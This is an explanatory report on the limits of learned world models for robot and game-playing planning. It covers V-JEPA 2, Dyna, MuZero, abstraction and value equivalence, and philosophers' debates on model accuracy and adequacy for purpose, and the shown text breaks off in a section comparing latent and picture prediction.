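# Limits of learned world models for prediction and planning

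## What a world model is and how it is used to plan

A world model is a representation that predicts how an environment will change, usually given an action an agent might take. An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a person, an animal, a robot or a program that plays a game. Engineers have long written such models by hand, for example from the laws of mechanics. In artificial intelligence, the term now mostly refers to models that a neural network learns from recorded data, such as video from a robot's camera and the commands that moved the robot.

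An agent with a world model can test an action in the model before taking it in the world, where mistakes can waste time and money or break equipment. The agent then depends on the model's predictions, which come from limited data and leave out most of the world. The agent is also part of what it has to predict.

### The working parts

A delivery robot in an office corridor has to reach a room behind a closed door that may be locked. Its camera shows the door but not the bolt. The robot can drive up and push the door, or take a longer route to a second entrance that is always open.

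A state is a description of the environment at one moment. Here it would include the robot's position, the angle of the door and the position of the bolt. A state is complete if adding information about the past would not improve predictions. If the state includes the bolt's position, knowing when the caretaker locked the door does not help predict the next few seconds. Without the bolt's position, the past would help, because a robot that saw the caretaker turn a key has reason to expect a locked door.

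The transition function $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ gives the probability of each next state $s_{t+1}$, given the state $s_t$ and the action $a_t$ at time step $t$. If a door is unbolted and the action is "push", the function assigns a probability close to 1 to the door being open in the next state. A learned world model approximates this function or the corresponding function for sensor readings.

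A policy is a rule that maps an agent's observations, and its goal if it has one, to an action. "Push any closed door, and go round if it does not move" is a policy. This rule contains no explicit prediction, and a network can learn such a policy by copying demonstrations. A planner is a procedure that searches over action sequences and scores their predicted outcomes, so it needs a model.

Camera images are awkward to use for prediction because even a small colour image of 256 by 256 pixels contains almost 200,000 numbers, most of which have no bearing on the task. Many systems therefore use a learned network, called an encoder, to compress each observation into a vector called the latent state. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, warns against confusing this latent state, which the agent computes from its observations, with the real state of the environment.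 If the camera cannot show the bolt, no compression of the image will contain it. In an extreme case Zhu describes, an encoder turns every observation into the same constant, which makes the next latent state perfectly predictable but gives the agent no information.

Planning usually requires predicting more than one step ahead. A rollout is a multi-step prediction made by feeding a model's outputs back in as inputs. The model predicts a second latent state from the current latent state and a first action, then a third from that prediction and a second action, and so on. The rollout horizon is the number of steps a planner predicts ahead.

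### One cycle of planning

Most planners that use a learned model follow model predictive control, a method that control engineers developed for models with known equations. The planner plans several steps ahead, executes only the first, observes the result, and plans again. *V-JEPA 2* (2025), from Meta, describes an example with a robot arm on a table. JEPA stands for joint-embedding predictive architecture, in which the network predicts the latent state of a future picture rather than the picture itself. One planning cycle runs as follows.

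1. Observe. The camera takes a picture of the table, and the robot reads off the position of its gripper. A person has already supplied a second picture that shows the goal, for instance the cup in its new place.
2. Encode. The encoder turns both pictures into latent states.
3. Propose. The planner draws candidate action sequences at random. Each action is a small change in the gripper's position, angle and opening, with a limit of about 13 cm on the movement.
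4. Predict. The model produces a rollout for each candidate.
5. Score. The planner measures how far each rollout ends from the goal. It then draws new candidates around the best ones and repeats the prediction and scoring several times, a search technique known as the cross-entropy method.
6. Act. The robot executes the first action of the winning sequence, takes a new picture and starts again.

The quantity in step 5 is the planning score, by which the planner ranks predicted outcomes. Here it is

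$$\lVert \hat{z}_{t+H} - z_g \rVert_1,$$

the sum of the absolute differences between the entries of the predicted latent state $\hat{z}$ after $H$ steps and those of the goal's latent state $z_g$. The planner looks for the actions that make it smallest. It has no other notion of success.

The Meta researchers trained the predictor on under 62 hours of robot video, then ran it on arms in two laboratories not shown in that video. The arm reached a target position in every trial. It moved a cup to a new place in 16 of 20 trials and a box in 13 of 20. It grasped a box in only 5 of 20, even though grasping sounds easier than moving. These figures give only a rough idea of reliability, because the moving and grasping tasks used different goal pictures and 20 trials is a small sample.

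Much of the interest in latent states comes from the computing time they save. The planner took 16 seconds to choose an action when it searched 800 candidates in each of ten rounds. The researchers also tried Cosmos, a video generator from NVIDIA that they had retrained to respond to the robot's actions. With a tenth as many candidates, it took 4 minutes per action, or more than an hour to move one object. Both planners looked only one step ahead in this comparison. That was enough to move an object only because people had divided the task into stages, with one extra picture showing the object in the gripper and another showing it near its destination.

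Frequent observation lets the planner correct small prediction errors. If the gripper isn't quite where the model predicted, the next picture shows its actual position, and the planner starts from there. Some systems observe less often. In *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (2026), the robot executes the whole chosen sequence before it plans again, which saves computation but leaves errors uncorrected for longer.

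A new observation does not always help, though. Suppose the delivery robot pushes the door and it stays shut, so the camera shows the same closed door as before. If the model uses only the current image, it will make the same prediction again, and the robot will keep pushing. A model that also uses earlier observations and actions can at least learn that a failed push makes another failure likely.

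### Three uses of the term

The term "world model" has at least three uses, and Zhu calls its meaning surprisingly ambiguous. In reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards, the term usually has a narrow meaning, which *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives as a learned transition function together with a reward predictor. In this report, it mainly means a model that predicts the next state given an action, whether or not it also predicts rewards.

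Technology companies also apply the term to generators of interactive video. Google released one, Project Genie, in January 2026, which turns a short text or an image into a scene that a user can walk through. According to the Indian business newspaper Mint, a scene runs for at most 60 seconds before it starts to degrade, and the next aisle of a generated shop does not exist until the user enters it. This sense of the term overlaps with the first, since the Meta researchers could turn Cosmos into a predictor for planning. But a video that looks convincing can still show the wrong effect of a push.

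The remaining use concerns networks trained for some other purpose. In 2023 researchers examined a language model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Inside the network they found a representation of the board in which they could locate and change the colour of individual pieces. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has said that training a large language model amounts to learning a world model. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University disagrees, and calls such models "wordsmiths in the dark". Even where such a representation exists, it describes the present, and an agent would still need some way to get predictions out of it.

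### From Craik to the systems of 2026

In *The Nature of Explanation*, the Scottish psychologist Craik (1943) proposed that an organism might carry in its head a "small-scale model" of reality and of its own possible actions. It could then try out alternatives and react to situations before they arose. He compared such a model to Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like the sea but adds up oscillations so that the result follows the water level. Craik wrote that a model works like its target only in the aspects under consideration, and that because it is a different thing it is bound to break down somewhere.

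By 1990 researchers had programs that learned a model and used it. Jürgen Schmidhuber gave a controller a separate module, which he called the world model, that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. In the same year, Sutton's *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* presented Dyna, a family of programs that practise alternately on the real environment and on a learned model of it. Sutton tested it on a maze of 6 by 9 squares. With 100 practice steps in the model for every real step, the program generally found the shortest path by its fourth trip. Without the practice steps, it needed many more trips.

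Sutton then blocked the short path after 1,000 steps and opened a longer one. Two versions of Dyna found the new route after about 800 further steps, while another received almost no reward from then on. Changes in the environment are a problem for any learned model, and Sutton's program had the advantage of always knowing exactly which square of the maze it was in.

Neural networks later made it possible to work from pictures. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, used a video game in which the player dodges fireballs. They recorded 10,000 games of random play, trained an encoder to compress each frame to 64 numbers, and trained a second network to predict the next frame's 64 numbers and whether the player would die. They then trained a very small controller entirely inside this model. In the real game, the controller survived about 1,100 time steps on average, above the 750 needed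 to count as solving the task. This was the best result from five settings for the amount of randomness in the model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) attributes the novelty to the tools, since the basic design was already 28 years old.

Ha and Schmidhuber's controller reacts to the latent state and the predicting network's memory instead of searching over plans. The model's predictions were used earlier, to train the controller. Training a policy this way is the main alternative to planning with the model when acting, and both depend on the model in much the same way. Ha and Schmidhuber required the model to be "sufficiently accurate for its purpose". Their model did not keep the number of monsters right, but this turned out not to matter for dodging fireballs.

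The systems of 2026 are far larger than earlier ones but plan in the same way. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained predictors of up to 8 billion parameters on data from 12 kinds of robot, including 6,692 hours of recorded actions, roughly a hundred times what the V-JEPA 2 robot model used. The planner still receives a goal picture, samples action sequences and compares latent states. Only the models with 2 billion parameters or more kept the gripper closed after a grasp, while the smaller ones often opened it and dropped the object.

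### What will happen, and what would happen

A passive model, one that learns from video alone, predicts what the camera will show next. A planner needs to know what would follow if the robot did one thing rather than another. Zhu points out that a passive model averages over the actions in its data. For a history of observations $h$ and a next observation $o$, the relation is

$$p(o \mid h) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid h)\, p(o \mid h, a),$$

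where $\pi(a \mid h)$ is how often the people or machines in the recordings chose action $a$. Suppose the recordings come from a security camera in the corridor, and nearly everyone who walks up to the door has a key. The passive model will predict, correctly, that the door opens when someone approaches. For a robot without a key this is useless. The V-JEPA 2 researchers met the same limit, which is why they added a second stage of training on recordings that included the robot's movements.

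Recording actions does not fully solve the problem. If staff push the door only after unlocking it, pushes and open doors occur together in the data, so even a model that takes the action into account will overestimate the chance that the robot's push will open the door.

A model can also predict one step accurately but many steps poorly. During ordinary training, it receives the true latent state at each step and predicts the next one. During planning, it receives its own earlier predictions, so errors can grow along the rollout. Zholus and colleagues therefore split the training weight equally between one-step predictions and rollouts. V-JEPA 2's training includes two-step rollouts, but its accuracy still falls as rollouts get longer. Looking further ahead also makes the search harder, because the number of possible action sequences grows quickly. With four possible actions at each step,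 there are 16 two-step sequences and more than a million ten-step sequences.

A single error figure would reveal little about the delivery robot's model. As the robot drives up the corridor, the model could predict every picture almost perfectly, because a closed door looks the same from one moment to the next. The choice between pushing the door and going round depends on whether the door will move, and that may be the only prediction the model gets wrong. Whether a learned world model is accurate therefore depends on what it is predicting, how far ahead, and for which decisions.

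## What it means for a model to be accurate

Philosophers of science argued about the accuracy of models long before neural networks learned them from video. Most of their examples are models that scientists wrote by hand to describe animal populations, groundwater or the climate. In their terms, a model's target is the part of the world it represents. The target of a storm model is the weather over some region, and the target of the delivery robot's model is the corridor with its doors.

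### Similar in which respects, and how closely

A model differs from its target in almost every way, and its users have to know which differences to ignore. Levins (1966) used a map as an example in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*. Places that touch on the map touch in reality, and relative distances correspond, but the colours are arbitrary and a microscope would show only the fibres of the paper. Map users know this, but Levins warned that it is not always obvious when someone studying a mathematical model is examining a feature that has no counterpart in its target.

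For the philosopher Ronald Giere, a model fits the world in particular respects and to a particular degree. Anything resembles anything else in some way, so a claim of similarity is empty unless we specify both. The Earth and the moon, for instance, move very nearly like two points that attract each other under Newton's laws. Here the respects are position and velocity, and the degree is "very nearly". Two points have no tides, so a harbour master could not use this model to predict them. In *How Models Are Used to Represent Reality*, Giere (2004) adds that scientists use a model to represent some aspect of the world for a specific purpose.

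Michael Weisberg's book *Simulation and Similarity* (2013) turns similarity into a score. In simplified form it is

$$S = \frac{w(M \cap T)}{w(M \cap T) + w(M \setminus T) + w(T \setminus M)},$$

where $M$ is the set of the model's features, $T$ is the set of the target's features, and $w$ adds up the weights that a scientist gives to the features in a set. Suppose the robot's model shares four features with the corridor and lacks one, the bolt. With equal weights the score is 4/5, or 0.8. If the bolt matters sixteen times as much as each of the others, the score falls to 4/20, or 0.2, although the model is the same.

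*Holistic Modeling* objects that this account is too abstract to capture how scientists judge fit in practice, for example when they choose the parameter values that make the observed data most probable. Nguyen and Frigg, in *Scientific Representation*, reject resemblance as an explanation of how models represent things. But neither objection supports a single overall measure of accuracy that is independent of what the user wants to know.

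### Generality, realism and precision

Levins called it naive to try to avoid this choice in population biology by putting everything into the model. A faithful model of interacting species would need perhaps 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of parameters, some of which would take a lifetime to measure. The computers of 1966 could not solve the equations, and no one could have made sense of a solution.

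Measurement and computing are smaller obstacles for learned models. Training sets all the parameters of a neural network, so nobody has to measure them one by one. Levins's complaint that nobody could interpret the result still applies.

Levins argued that biologists have to simplify, so they cannot maximise generality, realism and precision together. Many fishery biologists gave up generality. They modelled the short-term behaviour of particular organisms, measured the relevant parameters and got precise predictions for that situation. Physicists who moved into biology tended to give up realism. Their equations for predators and prey left out time lags and the effect of crowding, in the hope that the errors would cancel. Levins himself gave up precision. His models specified only that one quantity rises or falls with another, so they could predict which of two environments would have the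 more specialised species, but not how much more specialised those species would be.

Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, denied that such a trade-off is necessary. They compared two equations for the growth of a population $N$:

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = rN \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{dN}{dt} = rN + \alpha N^2.$$

They called a model more general if it applies to more real systems, and more realistic if it accounts for more variables known to have an effect. The equation with $\alpha$ includes the simpler one as the special case $\alpha = 0$, so it applies to everything the simpler one does and also to crowded populations. It also gives exact predictions once $r$ and $\alpha$ have numerical values. On these definitions, an extra term can make a model more general and more realistic without making it less precise.

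Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, answered that he had never denied that a poor model can improve in all three ways at once. His claim was that in a good model, a further gain in one quality usually means a loss in another. He also rejected the idea that zero is just another value for $\alpha$. At zero, a growing population grows forever, but with any negative $\alpha$ it levels off at $r/|\alpha|$. If $r$ is 0.1 and $\alpha$ is −0.0001, the limit is 1,000. At a population of 10, the two equations give growth rates of 1.00 and 0.99, a difference that would be hard to detect in field data.

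Adding detail can make a model less realistic. Plants need nutrients, and a model can represent all nutrients with a single variable. Levins pointed out that if a modeller replaces that variable with zinc and magnesium, the model implies that nitrogen, phosphorus and potassium don't matter.

The philosopher Odenbaugh sides with Levins because he thinks the trade-off concerns what people with limited abilities can do, as well as the formal properties of equations. *The Experiment-Applicability Tradeoff in Scientific Model Building* takes a similar view of a related trade-off, and its case studies present it as dependent on context rather than as a strict limit. Levins never proved that a limit exists in any particular case, and he put the burden of proof on his opponents. His trade-off is therefore best read as a good description of practice, and Orzack and Sober's objection works against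 anyone who treats it as a law.

Levins's remedy was to build several models that share a core assumption and simplify everything else differently. If they all give the same result, it probably comes from that assumption. He called truth found this way "the intersection of independent lies". Three such models all showed that uncertain environments favour species that can live in a broad range of conditions. But the result that fast-growing species have smaller average populations could reverse when he added a term for predation. *Forty years of 'the strategy'* (2006), Weisberg's defence of the article, treats this use of multiple idealised models as the article's central idea. The method depends on the lies being independent, but ten networks trained on the same recordings will share any gaps in those recordings.

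### Why a good fit does not verify a model

In the early 1990s, American agencies wanted computer models to be "verified" or "validated" before relying on them, for instance to judge whether a proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada would be safe. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, argued that nobody can verify such a model. Verifying a model means establishing that it is true, which is possible only in a closed system, where the model contains everything relevant and every part of it is known to be correct.

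They give the example of a person who says, "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." It rains, but the person is out because their mother has died. The statement was an honest and correct account of the plan, but it was incomplete. Groundwater models are incomplete in the same way. Nobody knows how easily water passes through the rock at every point, measurements usually cover much smaller volumes than the blocks in the model, and using the instruments involves further assumptions.

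A model that matches the data may still be false. Concluding that a model is true because the observations it predicts occurred is the logical fallacy of affirming the consequent. A different model might produce the same output, or two errors in one model might cancel. Modellers also commonly adjust a model's parameters until it fits one part of the records, then check it against the rest. According to Oreskes and colleagues, the model typically does poorly on this check and the modellers adjust the parameters again, which turns the test data into more tuning data.

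Successful predictions can confirm a model, and this confirmation grows with their number and variety but never reaches certainty. Oreskes and colleagues expected the same to be true of many biological, economic and artificial intelligence models.

They admit that the logical argument applies to every scientific hypothesis, including those that engineers rely on to build bridges, so by itself it gives no reason to distrust one model more than another. Their evidence about past forecasts is more useful here. Other researchers had taken groundwater models that matched historical data and compared their forecasts with what happened later. A review of five such studies found that none of the models had predicted the future accurately, usually because the modellers had misunderstood the system or had not anticipated a later change in conditions. Several models also relied on records too short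 to show the normal range of conditions. Five studies from one field is a small sample, but a learned model could fail for any of these reasons.

### Adequate for a purpose

The ecologist Rykiel (1996) cited colleagues who considered validation essential and others who considered it impossible. One way to resolve this disagreement is to test whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose instead of whether it is true, as Parker (2020) proposes in *Model Evaluation*. She points out that scientists usually know from the start that a model is false, because they put the simplifications in themselves. Saying that evidence confirms "the model" can then lead people to trust results that the evidence didn't test.

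Parker distinguishes succeeding once, which may be luck, from reliability in a type of use, which means the user is very likely to achieve the purpose each time. Her example is a model of storm surge, the local rise in sea level near a hurricane. Its purpose is to predict whether the water at particular places on the US coast will pass set danger levels within 48 hours. The type of use includes the forecasters at the National Hurricane Center, their usual method, working computers and a climate like today's.

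Adequacy therefore depends on the user, the method and the circumstances as well as on the model and its target. A weather model that forecasts well may do worse if the same forecasters give it less information about starting conditions. Adequacy also depends on which quantity the model is used to estimate. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes how climate scientists excluded or gave less weight to some models in CMIP6, an international comparison of climate models, when estimating future warming but not when estimating some other variables. Similarly, the robot arm using V-JEPA 2 was much better at moving a cup than at grasping a box.

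The direct way to test a model's adequacy is to try it on a sample of the uses it is meant for and count the successes. This is easy for a model that predicts the output of wind turbines, but for a model of how radioactive material would spread from a damaged reactor, it would require an accident. Evaluators can instead test the reactor model on other materials in other places, but good results from flat places provide only weak support if the reactor stands among hills.

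Oreskes and colleagues had already objected to the phrase "adequate for a given purpose". The engineers they criticised took the purpose to be compliance with federal regulations, which left open whether the regulations were adequate. If no model can meet a performance target, someone can also relax the target until one does. Parker's view cannot prevent this, but it requires people to state the purpose, which others can then dispute.

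Open-ended purposes are a more serious problem. A developer who trains a world model for any task a robot might be given cannot draw a sample of those tasks, because nobody has specified them. Parker suggests that evaluators who are unsure about one purpose can turn to an easier one, such as using climate models to find out what could happen instead of what will happen. But the easier purpose has to be stated too. Evaluators can also measure how accurately a model represents aspects of its target and decide later which purposes this supports. They still have to choose the aspects, and Parker stresses that an error in one part of a model may cancel an error in another.

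Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, finds a related difficulty in research on microbiomes, the communities of microbes that live in places such as the gut. Adequacy for purpose can stop being a good standard when some people generate the data and others use them. The developer of a general-purpose world model is in a similar position to the people who generate the data. Parker's view thus avoids the verification problem only when someone has stated the purpose and can test for it. Otherwise, the developer must rely on partial confirmation from many varied tests, as Oreskes and colleagues proposed.

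### What can enter a model at all

These tests compare a model with data that are already incomplete. In *The Philosophy of Physical Science* (1939), the astronomer Arthur Eddington illustrated this with a scientist who studies sea life using a net with a two-inch mesh. The scientist concludes from the catch that no sea creature is less than two inches long. An onlooker objects that the net could not have caught a smaller one. The scientist rejects the objection on the grounds that anything the net cannot catch is outside the subject.

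A robot's camera limits what a model can learn, because it cannot show the bolt inside a door. The choice of recordings also limits it. If engineers keep only successful demonstrations, the model gets no data on what happens after a robot drops a cup. Prior concepts also filter the data. Oreskes and colleagues report that geochemists often treat a mineral of mixed composition as if it were pure because they lack complete data on mixtures, even when they know the assumption is wrong to some extent. Bokulich and Parker (2021), in *Data models, representation and adequacy-for-purpose*, conclude that data are representations produced by a process of inquiry, and that people should judge them by their fitness for particular purposes.

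Finer measurement also has limits, because closely spaced drill holes can change how water flows through the rock, which is what the geologist wants to measure. Oreskes and colleagues note that someone would have to mine out the rock to know it completely.

If people know how their data were filtered, they can limit their claims to match, and the filter does little harm. A hidden filter is more dangerous because the test data have usually passed through the same filter as the training data, so testing can't show what is missing.

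### Hoffman's claim about perception

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman argues that evolution has given people a filter of this kind. In his interface theory, perception resembles a computer desktop, where the icons help the user without looking like the circuits. Suppose too little or too much salt will kill an animal. If its senses can send only two signals, "safe" and "deadly" will serve it better than "little" and "much", even though "deadly" doesn't distinguish too little from too much.

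Hoffman and his colleagues generalised the point in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2021). Their theorem compares two ways of choosing between options. A "truth" strategy works out the single most probable state of the world behind each perception and picks the option whose state has the higher payoff. A "fitness" strategy picks the option with the higher expected payoff. With $n$ possible perceptions, the probability that fitness strictly dominates truth is at least

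$$\frac{n-3}{n-1},$$

which is about 78% for 10 perceptions and 98% for 100.

This probability is taken over all possible payoff functions and prior probabilities, including payoff functions in which nearly equal amounts of food have unrelated values. In real environments, similar amounts usually have similar values. The "truth" strategy is also a weak opponent, because it ignores every state except the most likely one. An agent that kept the probabilities of all the states and averaged the payoffs over them would make the same choices as the fitness strategy. The truth strategy's disadvantage in the theorem therefore comes from discarding uncertainty at least as much as from perceiving the world accurately.

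The philosopher Manolo Martínez replied in 2019 that Hoffman's argument works only for animals that respond to simple cues. An animal that has to combine information from several sources to find out what is useful, he argued, does best by first working out the objective facts. Berke and colleagues (2022) ran evolutionary simulations with more than one goal. A person may want a stick for a fire one day and for self-defence the next, though the stick looks the same. As the number of independent goals grew, the difference between useful and truthful perception disappeared. This suggests that a model can distort the world and still work well for a single task, but that accuracy matters more as the number of tasks grows.

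### What "reliable" can mean

A claim that a model is reliable needs a class of questions $Q$, a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and a range of conditions $C$. It can then take the form

$$P\big(|\hat{y} - y| \le \varepsilon \,\big|\, Q, C\big) \ge 1 - \delta,$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the prediction, $y$ is the outcome and $\delta$ is the share of failures that the user will accept. For a yes-or-no question, a prediction is simply right or wrong, and the tolerance drops out.

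For the delivery robot, such a claim might be that in 95% of pushes during office hours, the model correctly predicts whether a door on this floor will open. Someone can test this by having the robot push a sample of doors. The claim doesn't cover the next building or how far a door will swing. The range of conditions is the hardest part to write down, because the corridor is an open system. If the caretaker starts locking doors at noon, the 95% figure no longer holds, even though the floor, the office hours and the camera images are the same as before.

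## Which details a model can leave out

A model that only has to answer certain questions can ignore whatever doesn't affect the answers. The delivery robot's model can leave out a door's colour, but leaving out its lock leads to bad plans. An abstraction treats many detailed states of the world as one, and there is an exact test for whether it loses anything that affects the answers.

### When merging states is harmless

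An abstraction sorts detailed states into groups. Merging the states in a group is harmless if they all give the same probabilities of moving to each group. In symbols, for any two states $s$ and $u$ in the same group, every action $a$ and every group $G$,

$$\sum_{s' \in G} p(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_{s' \in G} p(s' \mid u, a).$$

Mathematicians call a process with this property lumpable. If the agent also earns rewards, the states in a group must give the same reward for each action. A grouping that meets both conditions is a bisimulation, and the best plan found with it is also the best plan in the detailed world.

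A model doesn't need to predict which state within a group an action leads to. Pushing an unlocked red door leads to an open red door, and pushing an unlocked blue door leads to an open blue door, but the model can leave out the colour if both results belong to the group "open". Now suppose that red doors lead to rooms with an alarm, and setting it off reduces the robot's reward. The modeller has to split "open" by colour, and then "closed" as well, because pushing a red door and pushing a blue one no longer lead to the same group. A standard algorithm finds the coarsest harmless grouping in this way. It starts with groups of states that give the same rewards, splits any group whose members differ in their chances of reaching some other group, and repeats until no group needs splitting.

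In *STRIPS-WM*, Ajith and Chamzas (2026) apply a version of this test to robots whose actions have fixed outcomes. Two physical situations count as the same if they allow the same actions, those actions lead to the same abstract outcomes, and the situations satisfy the same goals. Their program learns to group situations this way from pictures taken before and after each action. They also train it to infer which action led from one picture to the next, which helps keep it from blurring the effects of different actions. If the recordings contain no example of an action in some group, the program treats this as evidence that the action is impossible there, although the robot may not have tried it. The program can make exceptions, but it is penalized for them.

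Few groupings of real situations pass the test exactly, so it helps to know what a small violation costs. Let the value of a state be the expected sum of future rewards, where a reward $k$ steps ahead counts for $\gamma^k$ of its size and the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1. Rewards lie between 0 and $R$. Suppose the grouped model is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$ about any reward, and by at most $\delta$ about the probability of landing in any set of groups. An agent that follows the best policy according to this model then has a regret, or shortfall against the best achievable value, of at most

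$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left(\varepsilon + \frac{\gamma\,\delta R}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

The bracket is the largest error from a single step. It adds the error in the reward to the error in the value of what follows. The

second error is at most $\delta$ times the greatest possible value, $R/(1-\gamma)$, discounted by one step. Dividing by $1-\gamma$ in front accounts for the errors from later steps. The factor of 2 is needed because the model may undervalue the best policy and overvalue the one the agent picks.

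If the rewards are exact and $\delta$ is 1%, the bound is 18% of the greatest possible value at $\gamma = 0.9$, when rewards count for roughly ten steps ahead. At $\gamma = 0.99$, when they count for roughly a hundred steps, the bound is 198%, which guarantees nothing. The actual loss may be far smaller than this worst case, but an agent that plans far ahead can't rely on the bound unless the merged states are almost identical.

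### A door that may be locked

Suppose half of all doors are permanently locked and the rest open at the first push. The robot cannot see the lock, and its model has a single state for "closed door". Merging locked and unlocked doors fails the test as badly as possible, because a push opens an unlocked door with probability 1 and a locked one with probability 0. If the model is trained on first pushes, it will predict that a push opens the door with probability 0.5.

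That prediction is calibrated, meaning events given a probability of 0.5 happen half the time. Tests on doors the robot has not touched before will reveal no problem with the model.

The model's predictions become wrong when the robot predicts several pushes. After a failed push, the model returns to the state "closed door", so it again predicts a 0.5 chance that the next push will open the door. It therefore gives three failures in a row a probability of $0.5^3$, or 12.5%. The true probability is 50%, because half the doors are locked and never open.

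This error changes the plan, because the model implies that the robot needs two pushes on average to open a door. If a push takes 5 seconds and the detour takes 60, the model's estimate for pushing is 10 seconds, so pushing looks better than going round however many pushes have already failed.

More data of the same kind will not help. Suppose half the doors are locked and the recordings show a robot that gives each door up to three pushes. Each unlocked door adds one success and each locked door adds three failures, so a quarter of the pushes succeed. The model will predict 0.25, which is too low for a first push and too high for any later one. The prediction also depends on the robot's three-push limit, which is not a property of the doors.

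The modeller can solve the problem by adding memory, replacing "closed door" with two states, "closed, not yet pushed" and "closed after a push". A push opens the door with probability 0.5 from the first state and 0 from the second, so the probability of three failures becomes $0.5 \times 1 \times 1$, or 50%. The best plan is now to push once and go round if the door stays closed, which takes $5 + 0.5 \times 60 = 35$ seconds on average.

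The state "closed, not yet pushed" still merges locked and unlocked doors. This works only if the robot meets them in the same proportions as in its data. In a building where 90% of doors are locked, the prediction for the first push will be wrong, although the prediction after a failed push will still be right.

If unlocked doors sometimes stick and open on only 80% of pushes, one failed push no longer proves that a door is locked. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a door is locked after $k$ failures is $1/(1 + 0.2^k)$. The next push has a 13% chance of opening it after one failure and a 3% chance after two. The robot can store this probability instead of its whole history, because nothing else in the history helps predict the result of the next push.

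### Models that only get values right

Bisimulation requires correct probabilities for every action, including those no sensible agent would take. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues proposed a weaker requirement in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They argued that a model with limited capacity should devote it to what the planner will use.

Planners often compare policies by their values, which they can compute by repeating a calculation called a Bellman update. For a policy $\pi$ and any function $v$ that gives each state a number, the update is

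$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(s, A) + \gamma\, v(S')\,\big],$$

where $A$ is the action that $\pi$ picks in state $s$, $r$ is the reward and $S'$ is the next state. Repeated from any starting function, the update converges on the value of the policy. Grimm and colleagues call two models value equivalent, with respect to a set of policies and a set of functions, if they give the same updates for every policy and function in those sets.

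A value-equivalent model can leave out a great deal. For a policy that always uses the open entrance, a model could predict that closed doors explode when pushed and still be value equivalent to the real corridor. Even for a policy that pushes doors, the model only has to match average values. It can replace an even chance of reaching a state worth 10 or a state worth 0 with a certain move to a state worth 5.

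A model can leave out fewer details as the sets of functions and policies grow. In a world with 100 states and 4 actions, the transition function contains 39,600 free numbers. Requiring correct updates for 10 independent functions under 4 independent policies still leaves up to 36,000 of them free. With 100 independent functions, only the true model remains. Grimm and colleagues also proved that the usual training method, which makes the observed transitions as probable as possible, can miss a value-equivalent model even when the network can represent one.

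A follow-up, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), develops a version that needs no separate set of functions. The model only has to give the correct long-run value for each policy in a chosen set. But to guarantee that planning finds the best policy, that set has to include every policy that always takes the same action in the same state. Someone who already knew which policies were good could choose a much smaller set, but planning is meant to find those policies.

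### What MuZero's model gets right

DeepMind's MuZero plays Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level with a model of this kind. An encoder turns the current position into a latent state. A second network takes a latent state and an action and predicts the next latent state and the reward. A third takes a latent state and estimates its value and how likely MuZero is to choose each move. MuZero uses these move probabilities, called the policy prior, to decide which moves to explore first in a tree search.

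In training, the model starts from a real position and receives the next few actions actually played. At each step, training compares the model's outputs with the actual reward, the moves that the tree search favoured, and a value calculated from later rewards and a further search. It never compares the latent state with the next picture. The latent state can therefore leave out a video game's scenery without increasing the training error, but training also does not require it to keep a detail that has not yet affected rewards or moves.

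In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested whether the model MuZero learns is value equivalent. They trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a spacecraft and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. They compared the rewards each model predicted for a sequence of actions with the actual rewards.

Predictions a few steps ahead were almost exact for the agent's own policy, but the error grew with longer sequences. The error was also larger for action sequences the agent was unlikely to choose. In the cart and spacecraft tasks, models saved early in training were poor at evaluating the better policies the agents learned later. So the models were least accurate about policies that could have improved the agent.

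He and colleagues then measured how much this hurts planning. They removed MuZero's value estimates from the search, so it had to rely on the model's predicted rewards, and let it explore all moves equally instead of following the policy prior. With the learned model, this search worked to some extent on the cart but failed completely on the other two tasks. When they restored the policy prior, planning did better than the prior alone on the cart and spacecraft tasks, though the improvement was much smaller than with a perfect model. Planning did not improve on the prior in Breakout. In a further test on the cart, the prior kept the search among moves where the model was more accurate.

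These were small games with no randomness or hidden information, and He and colleagues warn against applying the results to programs that add other training signals. The experiments also don't refute the value equivalence principle, because the trained models never satisfied it. In practice, though, training on values teaches a model to leave out details that made no difference to the policies it was trained on, and a planner may need those details to evaluate a new policy. He and colleagues suggest that training a model to reconstruct observations might help it generalise from limited data, because each observation contains much more information than a reward.

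### Predicting latent states or pictures

Researchers have long disagreed about whether to train models to reconstruct pictures. Yann LeCun, who proposed the JEPA design in 2022, argues that models should predict latent states and never reconstruct observations. His strongest reason is that much of any picture is unpredictable and irrelevant. Sunlight moving across the corridor floor changes thousands of pixels, and a model trained to reproduce them will use capacity on the sunlight, while a model that predicts latent states can leave it out. Latent prediction also made planning much faster in Meta's robot experiments.

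Xing, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critiques of World Models*, reply that latent prediction has no anchor in the data. Let $h$ be the encoder, $f$ the world model and $g$ a decoder that turns latent states back into pictures. For an observation $o$, an action $a$ and the next observation $o'$, the two training errors are

$$L_{\text{latent}} = \lVert f(h(o), a) - h(o') \rVert, \qquad L_{\text{gen}} = \lVert g(f(h(o), a)) - o' \rVert.$$

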